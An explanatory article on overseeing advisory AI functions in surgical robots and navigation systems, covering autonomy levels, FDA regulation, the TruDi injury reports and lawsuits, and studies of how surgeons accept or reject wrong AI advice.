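# Overseeing surgical robots that give advice: monitoring and accountability in hospitals

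## What surgical robots do and what it means for one to give advice

A surgical robot is a machine that holds and moves instruments during an operation, in most cases under a surgeon's continuous control. For most of their history these machines have been passive, acting only as the user moves or sets them, and have provided no judgement about the patient. More recently, manufacturers have added software that produces something like a judgement. It may show how hard an instrument is pulling, colour a nerve on the screen, or propose where to drill. Such a feature is an advisory function, meaning software that gives the surgical team information intended to influence a decision.

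### How a teleoperated robot works, and who is involved

Most robots in operating theatres are teleoperated, meaning the surgeon steers the instruments from a separate console. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, lists the usual parts in *Computer-Assisted Surgical Systems*. The surgeon sits at the console and sees inside the body in three dimensions through an endoscope, a camera on a thin tube. A bedside cart carries three or four jointed arms, which hold the camera and instruments and reach the patient through small cuts. Another cart holds supporting equipment such as the light source and suction pump.

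Software connects these parts. As Yip and Das explain in *Robot Autonomy for Surgery* (2017), it calculates how each joint of the arm must turn to move the tool as the surgeon wants, and the surgeon never sees this calculation. The FDA says the device "is not actually a robot" because it cannot operate without direct human control.

The surgeon decides what to cut, working with a theatre team of anaesthetists, nurses, assistants and trainees. In robotic surgery, the surgeon sits apart from both the patient and the team. *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* (2026), a review by clinicians and engineers in London, Milan and Mexico City, links this separation to changes in how team members interact. It also raises a problem specific to advice. When a decision comes from an AI model, the surgeon's authority may weaken, and people may no longer be sure who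 is in charge.

Outside the theatre, the manufacturer builds the robot, writes its software and trains new and experienced users. The hospital buys the machine, checks that each surgeon has the training and credentials to use it, and makes sure other staff learn to use it. The regulator, which in the United States is the FDA, decides whether the manufacturer may sell the device and for which uses. The FDA does not supervise surgeons' training and generally does not regulate how doctors treat patients. The hospital and its surgeons therefore decide who uses a robot and for which operations.

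### Autonomy levels

Engineers give surgical robots an autonomy level from 0 to 5, based on how much of a surgical task the robot carries out itself. The idea came from self-driving vehicles, according to *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation*. In *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024) applied levels 1 to 5 to the 49 surgical robots they found in FDA records from 2015 to 2023. They placed 42 at level 1, four at level 2, three at level 3 and none higher. Only 19 came with data from clinical testing.

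| Level | Name | What the robot does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No autonomy | Nothing; the surgeon's hand moves the tool | An ordinary keyhole-surgery grasper |
| 1 | Robot assistance | Follows the surgeon's movements | Intuitive's da Vinci |
| 2 | Task autonomy | Carries out a preset action for one task | AquaBeam, which removes prostate tissue with a water jet once the treatment map is complete |
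| 3 | Conditional autonomy | Produces a plan for the individual patient and carries it out under supervision | TSolution One, which mills bone for knee and hip implants |
| 4 | High autonomy | Performs a procedure with minimal intervention | Disputed; some place laser eye surgery here |
| 5 | Full autonomy | Performs the whole operation with no human involved | None |

Papers don't always assign the same level to the same kind of robot. *Surgery 4.0*, a 2026 review, puts robotic bone milling at level 4 because the machine removes the bone by itself once the surgeon has approved the plan. Lee and colleagues put the same kind of milling at level 3. The gradings differ partly because they count different things. *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery* reserves level 4 for systems that carry out complete procedures independently, and milling a cavity is only one part of a joint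 replacement. A hospital that sees a level number in a sales brochure would do better to ask which movements the robot makes on its own and who approves them.

Research robots have gone further on animals and animal tissue. *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* lists one autonomous system that worked on gallbladder removal in pig specimens and another that joined pig intestine. Surgeons still control operations in hospitals, as Nordqvist reported in *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room* (2026).

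### Why advice needs its own scale

Autonomy levels grade what a robot carries out, so they can miss advice altogether. Suppose two hospitals use the same level 1 robot to remove gallbladders. In one, the screen shows only the camera picture. In the other, software colours the duct that the surgeon should clip and cut. Neither robot moves by itself, so both stay at level 1. But if the software colours the wrong duct, the surgeon may cut it.

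An older, more detailed description of autonomy does cover this case. According to *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation*, the international technical report IEC/TR 60601-4-1 separates four things a medical system can do with an option: generate it, select it, execute it and monitor it. Software that marks a drilling point on a screen generates an option and perhaps selects one, but doesn't execute it. The single number from 0 to 5 simplifies that scheme and hides the difference between a robot that only follows the surgeon and one that also guides the surgeon through its screen.

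In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that contain generative AI, with comments open until 19 October (FDA, 2026). FDA Law Blog's *Regulating a Moving Target* describes the paper's two axes. The first runs from "non-directive" functions, through functions that direct an action, to functions that take action, at first under a clinician's supervision and finally alone. The second measures how much harm would follow if somebody relied on a wrong output. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) adds that the agency treats the line between informing and directing as a possible continuum. For example, a conversational tool might start with general information and become more directive as the exchange goes on. The FDA paper is not binding and covers only generative AI, but its first axis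 is close to what a hospital needs for sorting advice in theatre.

### From a measurement to a block

Advisory functions differ in how strongly they influence a decision. From weakest to strongest, software can display a measurement, label anatomy, warn, recommend a step, or block an action. This practical ranking is unofficial, and a small design change can move a function along it. For example, adding a red band near the top of a force gauge brings it close to a warning.

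The Force Gauge on Intuitive's da Vinci 5 robot is a dial like a speedometer that shows the force at the instrument's tip, from 0 to 6.5 newtons (Intuitive, 2025). It works with special instruments that also let the surgeon feel the force through the hand controls. The surgeon still decides how much force is too much. But the dial is meant to change what surgeons do, and one surgeon the company quotes expects it to help refine technique.

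Sensing equipment can also introduce risks. Intuitive (2026) warns against using the force-feedback needle driver in hysterectomy (removal of the womb) and myomectomy (removal of fibroids) because of a risk of vaginal bleeding that may require the patient to return to hospital.

A label goes further by identifying a structure or showing where it lies. TESSA, a system from the device maker Smith+Nephew, does this in keyhole knee surgery. It turns an MRI or CT scan into a three-dimensional model of the patient's anatomy. Eydis reported in *FDA clears Smith+Nephew's AI-powered arthroscopy platform* (2026) that TESSA lays this model over live video from inside the joint. The surgeon uses the overlay to place the femoral tunnel, the hole in the thigh bone that holds a new anterior cruciate ligament. TESSA also helps to plan the tunnel, so it falls between labelling anatomy and recommending a step.

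Bone suits this method because it keeps its shape, so a model from an earlier scan still fits on the day of surgery. Soft tissue shifts and deforms, and software that labels it is still mostly limited to research.

Warnings about dangerous tissue are at a similar stage. *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* lists a model that predicts "go" and "no-go" zones for dissection in gallbladder surgery. Marketing has sometimes promised more than this. Lee and colleagues quote a product description promising that the Senhance robot will automatically identify anatomy and "safety hazards". The machine-learning functions they found in FDA submissions were more modest: matching the patient to the scan, moving the camera and taking three-dimensional measurements.

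Some surgical robots already on sale recommend a plan before treatment begins. Lee and colleagues describe the Mona Lisa robot, which proposes a plan for prostate biopsy that the user can change. CyberKnife, a robot that treats tumours with radiation, generates a treatment plan, and Yip and Das note that the surgeon adjusts it before the robot carries it out.

Recommending the next step during a soft-tissue operation is harder. Intuitive has built models that answer questions about surgical video, using a dataset that records surgeons' reasoning about risk and next steps. The company reports that the models did much better than general-purpose AI systems in early testing. Those tests measured how well the models answered questions, so they don't show whether surgeons would operate better with the answers in front of them.

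With Mako, Stryker's robot for joint replacement, the surgeon holds and drives the cutting tool, and the robot's arm stops it at the edge of a planned volume. Engineers call this boundary a virtual fixture. The word "advice" fits less well here, because a surgeon can ignore a label but not a physical stop. But the boundary depends on an earlier judgement about where to cut. If that judgement is wrong, or if the plan does not line up with the bone, the arm will enforce the wrong boundary.

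### What hospitals can buy in late 2026

Most of the advisory functions that hospitals can buy for a teleoperated robot are at the light end of this range. The FDA had cleared the Force Gauge by September 2025 through its 510(k) route, in which a manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Intuitive announced it alongside in-console video replay and a feature that lets hospital teams process software updates remotely. Intuitive (2026) announced on 8 September that the force-feedback instruments had received the CE mark, which allows their sale in Europe, and that surgeons can follow the forces on a real-time display. Intuitive also expected to offer American hospitals an on-screen ruler for distances of 3 to 15 centimetres later in 2026, if the FDA cleared it.

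Intuitive's longer plan, presented in July 2026, has five layers: good data, meaningful insights, guidance during operations, "augmented dexterity" (AI help with precision and control), and supervised autonomy. The company called supervised autonomy a longer-term vision and set no dates. The telesurgery software it demonstrated at the same time is still in development and not for sale. The order of the layers matters more to a hospital than the last one because, if Intuitive keeps to it, theatre teams will be using on-screen guidance well before they work with a da Vinci that moves by itself.

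TESSA took a different route to market. On 6 July 2026 the FDA granted it De Novo classification, which is for new types of device with no equivalent already on sale. FDA (2026) placed it in class II, the middle tier of risk, for first-time ligament reconstructions in patients aged 18 and over. The order requires testing in a realistic model such as a cadaver or an animal, software checks, usability tests, and labelling that states the system's accuracy, but it does not list a clinical trial. The risks it lists include malfunction, software error and misuse, but it does not separately list a surgeon's over-reliance on a plausible but wrong overlay. Smith+Nephew planned to start selling TESSA in the third quarter of 2026, according to ReachMD.

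The FDA calls TESSA a navigation instrument, and it is not a robot. It tracks markers fixed to the anatomy and shows the surgeon where things are, but a person does all the drilling by hand. Video software, by contrast, analyses the camera picture and may have no connection to any robot. Some of it works only after the operation. Medtronic's Touch Surgery, for example, annotates a recording and emails it to the surgeon about five minutes after the case ends.

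Much of what researchers know about advice during surgery comes from navigation and video systems, including the reported injuries in sinus surgery discussed in the next section. This evidence applies to robots when the surgeon must also look at a screen and decide whether to trust what it shows. It applies less well when the robot's arms add force, delay or a physical stop.

Product names do not always match these categories. On 2 December 2026 the Chinese company Tinavi announced that its orthopaedic surgical robot had passed 510(k) review, with its American partner MPO as the applicant. *天智航：骨科手术机器人产品通过美国FDA 510(k)审查* (每日经济新闻, 2026) describes the product as a navigation system that uses CT images for first-time total knee and hip replacements with certain MPO implants. A buyer could not tell from the word "robot" whether any part of it moves a tool.

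The FDA's expectations for surgical robots are also changing. Kelly (2026), in *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots*, reported on a 50-page draft covering what manufacturers should submit before sale, and on a workshop planned for 2 and 3 December about robots with autonomous or remote capabilities.

### What surgeons want, and how few use it

*Are we developing the right intraoperative AI assistance?* (Badaloni, Kuiper and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 53 surgeons in 19 countries about AI help during operations. Each surgeon saw pairs of still images from robotic surgery on the oesophagus, one plain and one with an AI overlay, and rated how useful the function would be from 1 to 5. Anatomy recognition scored 4.57 and detection of structures at risk 4.45. A model that answers questions about the picture scored 3.94, guidance on decisions 3.51, and recognition of the current step of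 the operation 3.36.

The surgeons' scores did not consistently fall as the advice became more directive. Step recognition, which directs the surgeon very little, came last, while risk detection scored about as well as plain labelling. The surgeons seem to have preferred help with seeing to help with deciding, and they may have had little use for software that names a step they already know they are performing.

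Of the 53 surgeons, 42 had never used an AI tool during an operation and only one used such tools often, although 40 said they would be confident relying on a clinically validated one. The sample probably leans towards enthusiasts, since recruitment began at a course on minimally invasive surgery. Only 12 respondents usually operated with a robot, and responses to still images are weak evidence of how surgeons would find an overlay in a moving, bleeding field.

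Other surveys found similar interest but more dissent. In *Technological advancements in surgical laparoscopy considering artificial intelligence*, a German survey of 202 surgeons, 67.3% wanted software to show anatomical landmarks and 57.4% wanted warnings of tissue damage. In *Robotic vs. laparoscopic surgery at the operational level*, 55 surgeons ranked four possible additions to surgical robots. Twenty ranked AI guidance first, and 17 ranked it last.

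## Why rules written for instruments do not cover advice

Hospitals usually get an advisory function as part of a robot, or as an update to one they already own, so managers tend to treat it as equipment. Equipment rules suit a machine that moves only when the surgeon moves it, but they are poorly suited to software that can give wrong advice about the patient even when every part of the machine works.

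### What the equipment rules assume

Before a hospital buys a robot, managers weigh the price against the number of operations they expect surgeons to do with it. George writes in *Robotic Surgical Administrative Readiness* (2026) that hospitals still judge robots mainly this way, as expensive capital equipment. After the robot arrives, engineers service it and check that it meets its specification, and surgeons practise until they can handle it. If an arm jams, staff file a fault report. The manufacturer's warranty applies if the machine doesn't perform as specified.

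A hospital that approves a robot once and then maintains it to a fixed specification assumes that, apart from wear, the robot will keep behaving as it did when purchased. Fault reporting works only if staff can see a failure. If training ends when a surgeon can work the controls, the hospital is treating competence as manual skill. The warranty covers only departures from the specification, and the surgeon answers for the rest because a working instrument is assumed to do only what its user makes it do.

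### Behaviour can change after purchase

Software updates can change what a robot does without anyone touching its hardware. George points out that a machine bought in 2024 may work differently by 2027.

TruDi is a navigation system that displays the position of a surgeon's instruments on a scan of the patient's head. In September 2023 its supplier, Acclarent, warned hospitals that one software version showed the tip of a curette, a scraping tool, away from its true position. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023) attributes the fault to a "Software Design Change" and lists leaking spinal fluid, impaired vision and damage to the base of the skull among the possible consequences. The recall covered 141 units. Acclarent told hospitals to keep their curettes but not to use them with TruDi until they had installed the next software version. The recall record doesn't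 mention AI, but because the fault was in the software, a technician who inspected the curette would probably have found nothing wrong with it.

Some of the software may run outside the hospital. According to Eydis, TESSA, the overlay for knee surgery, uses cloud-based AI to build its model of the patient's anatomy, so engineers can't check that part by servicing the equipment in theatre.

Accuracy can also fall when nobody changes the software. In *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, a white paper from the Society of American Gastrointestinal and Endoscopic Surgeons (SAGES), Hashimoto, Marwaha and colleagues (2026) warn that a model's performance may change as patients, diseases and medical practice change. Routine maintenance would miss this change, known as drift, because an engineer compares the machine with its specification, and nobody compares its advice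 with what surgeons or pathologists later find.

### Wrong advice without a fault

In the earlier gallbladder example, the surgeon cuts a duct that the software has wrongly coloured, but the camera, screen and arms all work. The patient may become ill only days later, and staff will then file an incident report describing a bile duct injury. Because no equipment broke, the maintenance log will show nothing unusual, and staff will have no fault to enter on an equipment fault form.

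A missing warning is even harder to notice because the surgeon's screen looks ordinary. Hashimoto and colleagues describe a hypothetical video model that identifies surgical events with 98% accuracy but fails to detect bleeding behind surgical smoke.

When an error does leave traces, different people hold them. George describes clinical incident reports, technical maintenance records and the manufacturer's analytics as separate sources that are rarely combined. Small errors that would form a pattern in a combined record can therefore go undetected.

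Someone who knows that a robot's advice was wrong can report it through systems outside the hospital. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum publishes standard codes for device problems, and its latest guide, IMDRF (2026), includes a worked example of AI software failing on a chest X-ray. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* sorted reports to the FDA with the same scheme, which has a category for software problems that includes AI systems.

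Before a hospital can report an error, somebody has to notice it and suspect that it mattered. American hospitals must report when they learn of information reasonably suggesting that a device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, according to the FDA's *Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience*, a guide to its database of device reports. If a surgeon spots a wrong label and ignores it, nobody is hurt and the hospital doesn't have to report it under this rule, even though the next surgeon may miss the same error.

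Finding the reports afterwards is also slow. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* had to rely on manual screening of reports, partly because the standard names for medical devices include no codes specific to AI.

### Judgement, and who caused the harm

A new instrument mainly requires a surgeon to adapt physically, but Hashimoto and colleagues argue that an AI system requires the surgeon to understand the model's limits, recognise bias in its output, interpret that output correctly and know when to override it. They describe a surgeon who applies a risk score validated for planned hernia repair to an emergency trauma patient. Better hand control wouldn't prevent that mistake. Surgeons also can't fully examine the reasoning of many deep learning models, so Hashimoto and colleagues put more weight on training in a system's known failures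 than on repeated use.

The assumption about cause is the hardest to keep. George imagines a robot whose software labels tissue as possibly malignant and recommends a different surgical approach, which the surgeon follows. Pathology later shows that the label was wrong, and the changed approach has caused avoidable complications. The surgeon chose to follow the advice, the hospital selected and configured the system, and the manufacturer designed the algorithm but had no control over how the surgeon would respond. Under the equipment rules, this counts as a surgical decision made with a working machine, which is accurate but leaves out the reason for the decision, the robot's recommendation.

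Hashimoto and colleagues sort the risks by where they begin: in the AI system (biased training data, for example), in the clinician who uses it (accepting a plausible but wrong output), or in the institution that deploys it. Institutional risks include buying AI department by department, so that nobody sees the risks across the hospital, and having no audit that would reveal drift before a patient is harmed. In their example, a bile duct injury follows from five failures, two by the developer, two by the hospital and one by the surgeon. Equipment rules cover the device's physical condition and the surgeon's skill in handling it, but not most of the institution's own failures.

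### George's argument that the gap is structural

Babu George, of the business school at Alcorn State University in Mississippi, argues that as robots take on advisory roles, "governance frameworks designed for passive tools become structurally insufficient". More frequent maintenance or longer training would not fix this, because under those frameworks nobody is responsible for monitoring an algorithm's accuracy, detecting drift, or deciding when to override or suspend its recommendations.

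George illustrates this with an imaginary community hospital that has a well-trained surgical team and good results. During an operation, the robot's software misidentifies tissue. The hospital has no record of who approved activating the function, no way to tell the surgeon's error from the software's, and no channel for informing the manufacturer's engineers.

The paper reports no new data. George calls its central claim normative and theoretical, and builds it from existing literature and organisational theory. It includes no study comparing hospitals that govern advice separately with hospitals that don't, so it cannot show that the gap has injured patients or that closing it would prevent injuries. George describes the evidence for robust governance as strong, but the works cited for it include a review of how to set up a robotic surgery programme and run operating rooms efficiently,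 which is only distantly related to wrong advice.

George also calls for policies on overseeing algorithms only as a robot approaches autonomy level 2, which leaves out the level 1 robots that already give advice.

Still, the core of George's argument doesn't depend on a statistical finding, and a hospital can check it against its own policies. The argument is right about any hospital where it is nobody's job to find out if a labelling function has become less accurate.

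### The TruDi reports and lawsuits

TruDi is the best-documented case in which patients have blamed AI in a surgical guidance system for their injuries. The surgeon holds the instruments, so no robot is involved.

Acclarent (2021), then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced on 30 September 2021 that it had added AI to the system. The trade magazine MPO (2022) carried the company's description of two functions. TruSeg labels structures such as the eyes and brain on a CT scan taken before surgery, and the labels are used to alert the surgeon when a tracked instrument comes close. TruPath calculates the shortest route that doesn't cross bone. In the ranking used earlier, TruSeg counts as labeling and warning, while TruPath comes close to recommending a step.

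TruDi had been on the market for about three years by then, and the FDA had received eight unconfirmed reports about it, seven of malfunctions and one of an injury, according to Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026). After the AI was added, the FDA received unconfirmed reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events. At least 10 people were reportedly injured between late 2021 and November 2025. In most of these cases, TruDi allegedly gave surgeons the wrong location for their instruments inside the patient's head. One patient reportedly leaked cerebrospinal fluid from the nose, and in another case a surgeon reportedly punctured the base of the skull. Two patients allegedly had strokes after damage to a major artery.

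Both stroke patients sued in Texas. According to court filings cited in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1436* (2026), Erin Ralph had a sinuplasty on 23 June 2022. In this procedure, a surgeon inflates a small balloon to widen the opening of a sinus. Ralph's suit alleges that TruDi "misled and misdirected" the surgeon, who injured a carotid artery, one of the main vessels supplying the brain. Ralph's lawyer told a judge that the surgeon's own records gave no sign that the surgeon knew the artery was near. Surgeons later removed a section of Ralph's skull to give the brain room to swell.

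Donna Fernihough had the same procedure, with the same surgeon, in May 2023. Her suit alleges that a carotid artery "blew" during the operation and that she had a stroke the same day. It also alleges that Acclarent wanted AI in TruDi as a marketing tool, went ahead despite the surgeon's warning of unresolved problems, and aimed for only 80% accuracy in some of the new technology. Reuters couldn't establish whether the surgeon gave that warning, or verify either suit's allegations, because a court order restricts access to the supporting material. Acclarent paid the surgeon more than $550,000 in consulting fees through 2024, at least $135,000 of it related to TruDi. The surgeon declined to comment through a lawyer.

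Acclarent denies the allegations and says it distributed TruDi but did not design or manufacture it. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent and TruDi in 2024, told Reuters that "there is no credible evidence to show any causal connection" between the system, its AI and the alleged injuries. Integra says the reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi when something went wrong. Both suits were still open when Reuters published in February 2026.

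### Why the counts cannot identify the cause

Reports about TruDi rose about ninefold, from eight in three years (fewer than three a year) to a hundred in roughly four years (about 25 a year). But the reports don't include the number of operations. If surgeons used TruDi nine times as often after 2021, the rate of reports per operation would not have changed. This is why the FDA warns that device reports alone cannot establish how often an event happens or whether the rate has changed. People may also have become more willing to report, and the agency sometimes receives several reports about one incident.

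Even a real rise in injuries would not by itself show that the AI was the cause. TruDi locates instruments by electromagnetic tracking, according to the FDA clearance summary for its third version, which Innolitics reproduces. A pad generates a magnetic field, a sensor in the instrument's tip responds to it, and the software shows the tip's position on a scan that staff have matched to the patient's head. The AI labels the anatomy and plots the route. Most of the injury reports describe errors about the instrument's location, which seem to implicate the tracking or the matching of scan to patient at least as much as the AI. But an alert near an artery depends on all three, and the software changed in other ways over the same years. The 2023 recall also concerned a positioning error, but neither the recall record nor Reuters connects it to the two lawsuits.

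In the manufacturer's tests, the third version located instruments to within 1.2 millimetres on average in simulated use. These tests didn't measure how well the AI labels arteries in patients, and the FDA required no clinical data.

To find out what happened, a hospital would have needed records that a fault form doesn't collect.

| What the hospital would have needed to record | What it would help to establish |
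|---|---|
| Every TruDi operation, with the software version | Whether injuries per operation rose after the AI arrived |
| Whether the team had TruSeg and TruPath switched on | Whether injuries clustered where surgeons used the AI |
| The labels, route, alerts and instrument position on the screen | What the surgeon saw before the injury |
| The accuracy check after matching the scan to the patient | Whether a positioning error came first |
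| The surgeon's response | Whether the surgeon followed the guidance, rejected it or missed it |
| A later scan or expert review of the video | Where the instrument and the artery really were |

An automatic software log would supply only part of this. *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance* notes that such logs may not record the clinical setting in which an error occurred, which makes the error hard to reproduce. Reports of drug side effects, by comparison, include the dose, the batch number, the reason for treatment, other medicines and the outcome.

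A single hospital would probably still have had too few records. At least 10 injuries were reported across the country in four years, so most hospitals using TruDi may have seen none. They would have had to pool their data and count near misses as well. If surgeons switched the AI on mainly when the anatomy was difficult, that could also distort a comparison of operations with and without it.

Reuters also counted reports about AI devices generally, and the same limits apply to that count. It found at least 1,401 reports to the FDA between 2021 and October 2025 about products on the agency's list of 1,357 devices that use AI. Only about 115 of them mention problems with software, algorithms or programming. Most of the failures may have had nothing to do with software, or the people reporting them may not have been able to tell whether they did.

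Individual reports can also be disputed. At least 16 were about Medtronic's AI-assisted heart monitors allegedly missing abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed all 16, concluded that its device had missed one event, and attributed some of the others to how data was displayed. It could do this because it had records of the episodes. Without a record of what was on the screen, a hospital cannot check such a conclusion.

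### Surgeons already take advice

A surgeon might object that advice during surgery is not new. During a cancer operation, a pathologist may examine tissue and advise whether to remove more. Radiologists interpret scans, and navigation systems have guided instruments for years. All of this happens under existing rules, and the surgeon makes the final decision. On this view, a robot's advice is one more source of information, and separate oversight would add paperwork and make responsibility less clear than it is now.

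Much of this is correct. Hashimoto and colleagues agree that the operating surgeon still makes the final decision, and they note that courts have been reluctant to excuse doctors who blame a tool. George accepts that surgeons keep decisive control over the robots now on sale. The objection is also right about the simplest functions, such as a force gauge. An engineer can test the gauge against a known load, and ordinary maintenance will catch most of its errors.

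The comparison with pathologists works less well, because hospitals govern them as doctors rather than equipment. A pathologist is named and licensed, signs a report, and can explain it over the phone. Laboratories routinely compare the quick reading made during surgery with the final one, so they learn how often the two disagree. Hospitals therefore know how to govern advice and could borrow from these arrangements. But the arrangements don't cover software that comes with a robot unless somebody decides they should.

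Navigation systems such as TruDi are the closer precedent. The FDA cleared TruDi's third version as a "stereotaxic instrument", substantially equivalent to the second. Surgeons used TruDi under the existing rules and made the final decisions. Years after the two operations, the public record doesn't show whether the AI contributed to either injury.

The surgeon's final decision also protects the patient only if the surgeon can check the advice another way. A surgeon who can see a duct clearly can compare it with the coloured label. A surgeon working beside an artery hidden behind bone relies on the screen and has much less to compare it with.

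## How well surgeons catch wrong advice

Hospitals usually count on the surgeon to notice wrong advice and ignore it. Researchers have tested how reliably surgeons and other doctors do this, mostly with pictures, videos and written cases rather than real operations.

### An experiment with wrong incision overlays

Morais, Godbole and colleagues ran the test closest to robotic surgery. They showed 19 surgeons 20 still frames from robotic gallbladder removals, with overlays suggesting where to cut. The overlays were mock-ups rather than the output of a real AI system, and some were wrong.

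The surgeons accepted 43 of 71 wrong overlays (60.6%) and 76.9% of correct ones, according to STITCHES's *The surgeon in the loop* (2026), a newsletter summary of the paper. Overall, they made the right choice 65.4% of the time. The two acceptance rates are only 16 percentage points apart, so the surgeons told correct overlays from wrong ones only somewhat better than chance.

The sample is small. If every decision were independent, the true acceptance rate for wrong overlays could plausibly be anywhere from about 49% to 72%, and the real margin is probably wider because each surgeon made several decisions. The three percentages also imply that nearly a third of the overlays were wrong, far more than a hospital would tolerate in a product. The experiment can't show how often surgeons would follow a real system's mistakes during an operation, but it gives hospitals a reason not to assume that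 a surgeon's review will catch them.

### Two kinds of automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. It leads people to act on wrong advice and to overlook problems that the machine fails to flag. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* traces both forms of the bias to research on aviation and monitoring tasks.

The 60.6% acceptance rate in the gallbladder experiment may overstate how often wrong advice misled surgeons, because some might have chosen the same wrong spot without an overlay. A stricter method counts only the cases in which someone first judges correctly and then changes to match wrong advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), 28 pathology experts judged alone and then with AI, and in 7% of consultations they changed a correct judgement to match wrong advice. The 7% can't be compared directly with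 the 60.6%, because it is a share of all consultations, including those with correct advice.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews the best-known medical experiment, an earlier one on mammograms by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. As in the gallbladder experiment, the error rate was unrealistically high and no patient's care depended on the answers.

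Experience therefore seems to help, but not to solve the problem. More experienced experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* also relied less on the AI. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports a much larger effect among 20 radiology residents. The odds of automation bias were about a tenth as high for residents at the higher level of training, but they were judging written cases.

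There is less evidence on how well surgeons catch problems the AI misses. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez describes, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. The researchers had deliberately filled the test set with AI errors, and ten readers is a very small sample. Still, the result is relevant to robots that warn about nearby arteries or ducts, because a surgeon might take the lack of a warning as a sign that the area is safe.

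People also follow wrong advice from other people. In another experiment in Sánchez's review, doctors received the same wrong advice attributed to either an AI or a human expert, and their accuracy fell by a similar amount. This supports the view that robot advice resembles the advice surgeons already take, but it also means that long practice with human advisers does not guarantee that surgeons will catch wrong advice.

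### Plausible answers about heart surgery

Advice in words is difficult to check in a different way, because the surgeon has to follow an argument rather than compare a coloured area with the tissue under it. In *Blinded two-phase evaluation of large language models in complex cardiac surgery* (Leon, Feng and colleagues, 2026), five senior heart surgeons rated answers from five language models to 15 realistic cases. They marked each answer yes or no on ten criteria, including patient safety. They then saw reference answers written by three other surgeons and could change their ratings.

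They changed 7.57% of all ratings from yes to no and 2.59% from no to yes. On the five most heavily weighted criteria, the figures were 10.16% and 3.68%. Leon and colleagues call a change from yes to no overacceptance, because the surgeon had approved something that later looked wrong.

In one case, the five models had to recommend a ring size for a mitral valve repair. Four recommended 30 to 32 millimetres, while the reference answer was 36 to 38. Their orderly, detailed steps made the wrong size look carefully worked out. In another case, a patient was deteriorating after a Fontan procedure, an operation that sends blood from the veins directly to the lungs. Too little blood was returning to the heart, so the patient needed fluid. GPT-4 recommended a diuretic, which removes fluid and could have caused the circulation to collapse. The rest of its analysis was mostly correct, so a surgeon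 skimming it could easily have missed the error.

These cases are more persuasive than the percentages. The surgeons agreed with one another only slightly more than chance would predict, scoring 0.08 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement, and 0.13 after they saw the reference answers. Some may have changed their ratings to defer to those answers, which would itself be a case of following advice. The surgeons also didn't write their own plans first, so the study can't show whether the models would have made their decisions worse. The models are old by late 2026, and newer ones would probably make fewer of these mistakes, but the mistakes they did make wouldn't necessarily be easier to notice.

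### When advice helps

Before switching off every advisory function because some advice is wrong, a hospital would need to consider how much surgeons miss without help. In *AI-Assisted Recognition of Actual Ureteral and Pancreatic Injuries in Laparoscopic Colorectal Surgery*, Ryu, Kamada and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 150 surgeons to watch clips of keyhole bowel operations either plain or with overlays from EUREKA, commercial software that colours anatomy. Three of the five clips showed real injuries, two to a ureter (the tube that carries urine from a kidney to the bladder) and one to the pancreas.

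| Injury in the clip | Recognised with overlay | Recognised without | Difference in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ureter, apparently routine operation | 40.0% | 22.7% | 17.3 (2.9 to 31.8) |
| Ureter, difficult operation | 50.7% | 28.0% | 22.7 (7.4 to 37.9) |
| Pancreas | 77.3% | 70.7% | 6.7 (−7.4 to 20.8) |

The confidence intervals, which give the range of true differences reasonably compatible with the data, are wide. For the first ureter injury, the interval runs from a benefit of 3 points to a benefit of 32. For the pancreas, it runs from a modest harm to a substantial benefit.

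Even with the overlay, about half or more of the surgeons missed each ureter injury. Only about a fifth spotted it during the 10 or 18 seconds it took the operating surgeon to cause it, compared with about one in twenty without the overlay. The overlay didn't significantly increase false alarms in the two clips without an injury. Among the 53 surgeons with an advanced keyhole-surgery certificate, fewer recognised the pancreatic injury with the overlay (70.4%) than without it (84.6%). The group is small enough that this could easily be chance, but Ryu and colleagues suggest that overlays may sometimes distract experts.

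The surgeons knew they were looking for injuries. Each of the three situations in the table came from a single operation, so the results may depend on those cases. The benefit may have come simply from drawing attention to the ureter, because the study didn't compare the overlay with a hand-drawn highlight. The study also didn't include deliberately wrong overlays, so it measures how much advice can help but provides little evidence of how well surgeons reject errors. One of the researchers works for Anaut, which makes EUREKA, but took no part in the statistical analysis.

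Trainees may have more to gain. *An artificial intelligence-based navigation system for enhancing anatomical recognition and safety* (Sonoda, Abe and colleagues, 2026) tested an overlay for gallbladder surgery on ten trainees, who answered questions about ten-second clips. With the overlay, the share who chose a safe incision point rose from 58% to 90%, and the share who recognised the gallbladder's outline rose from 70% to 92%. The paper's discussion gives slightly different figures, including 64% and 62% without the overlay. The researchers excluded cases with moderate or severe inflammation, where the anatomy is hardest to see and trainees most need help.

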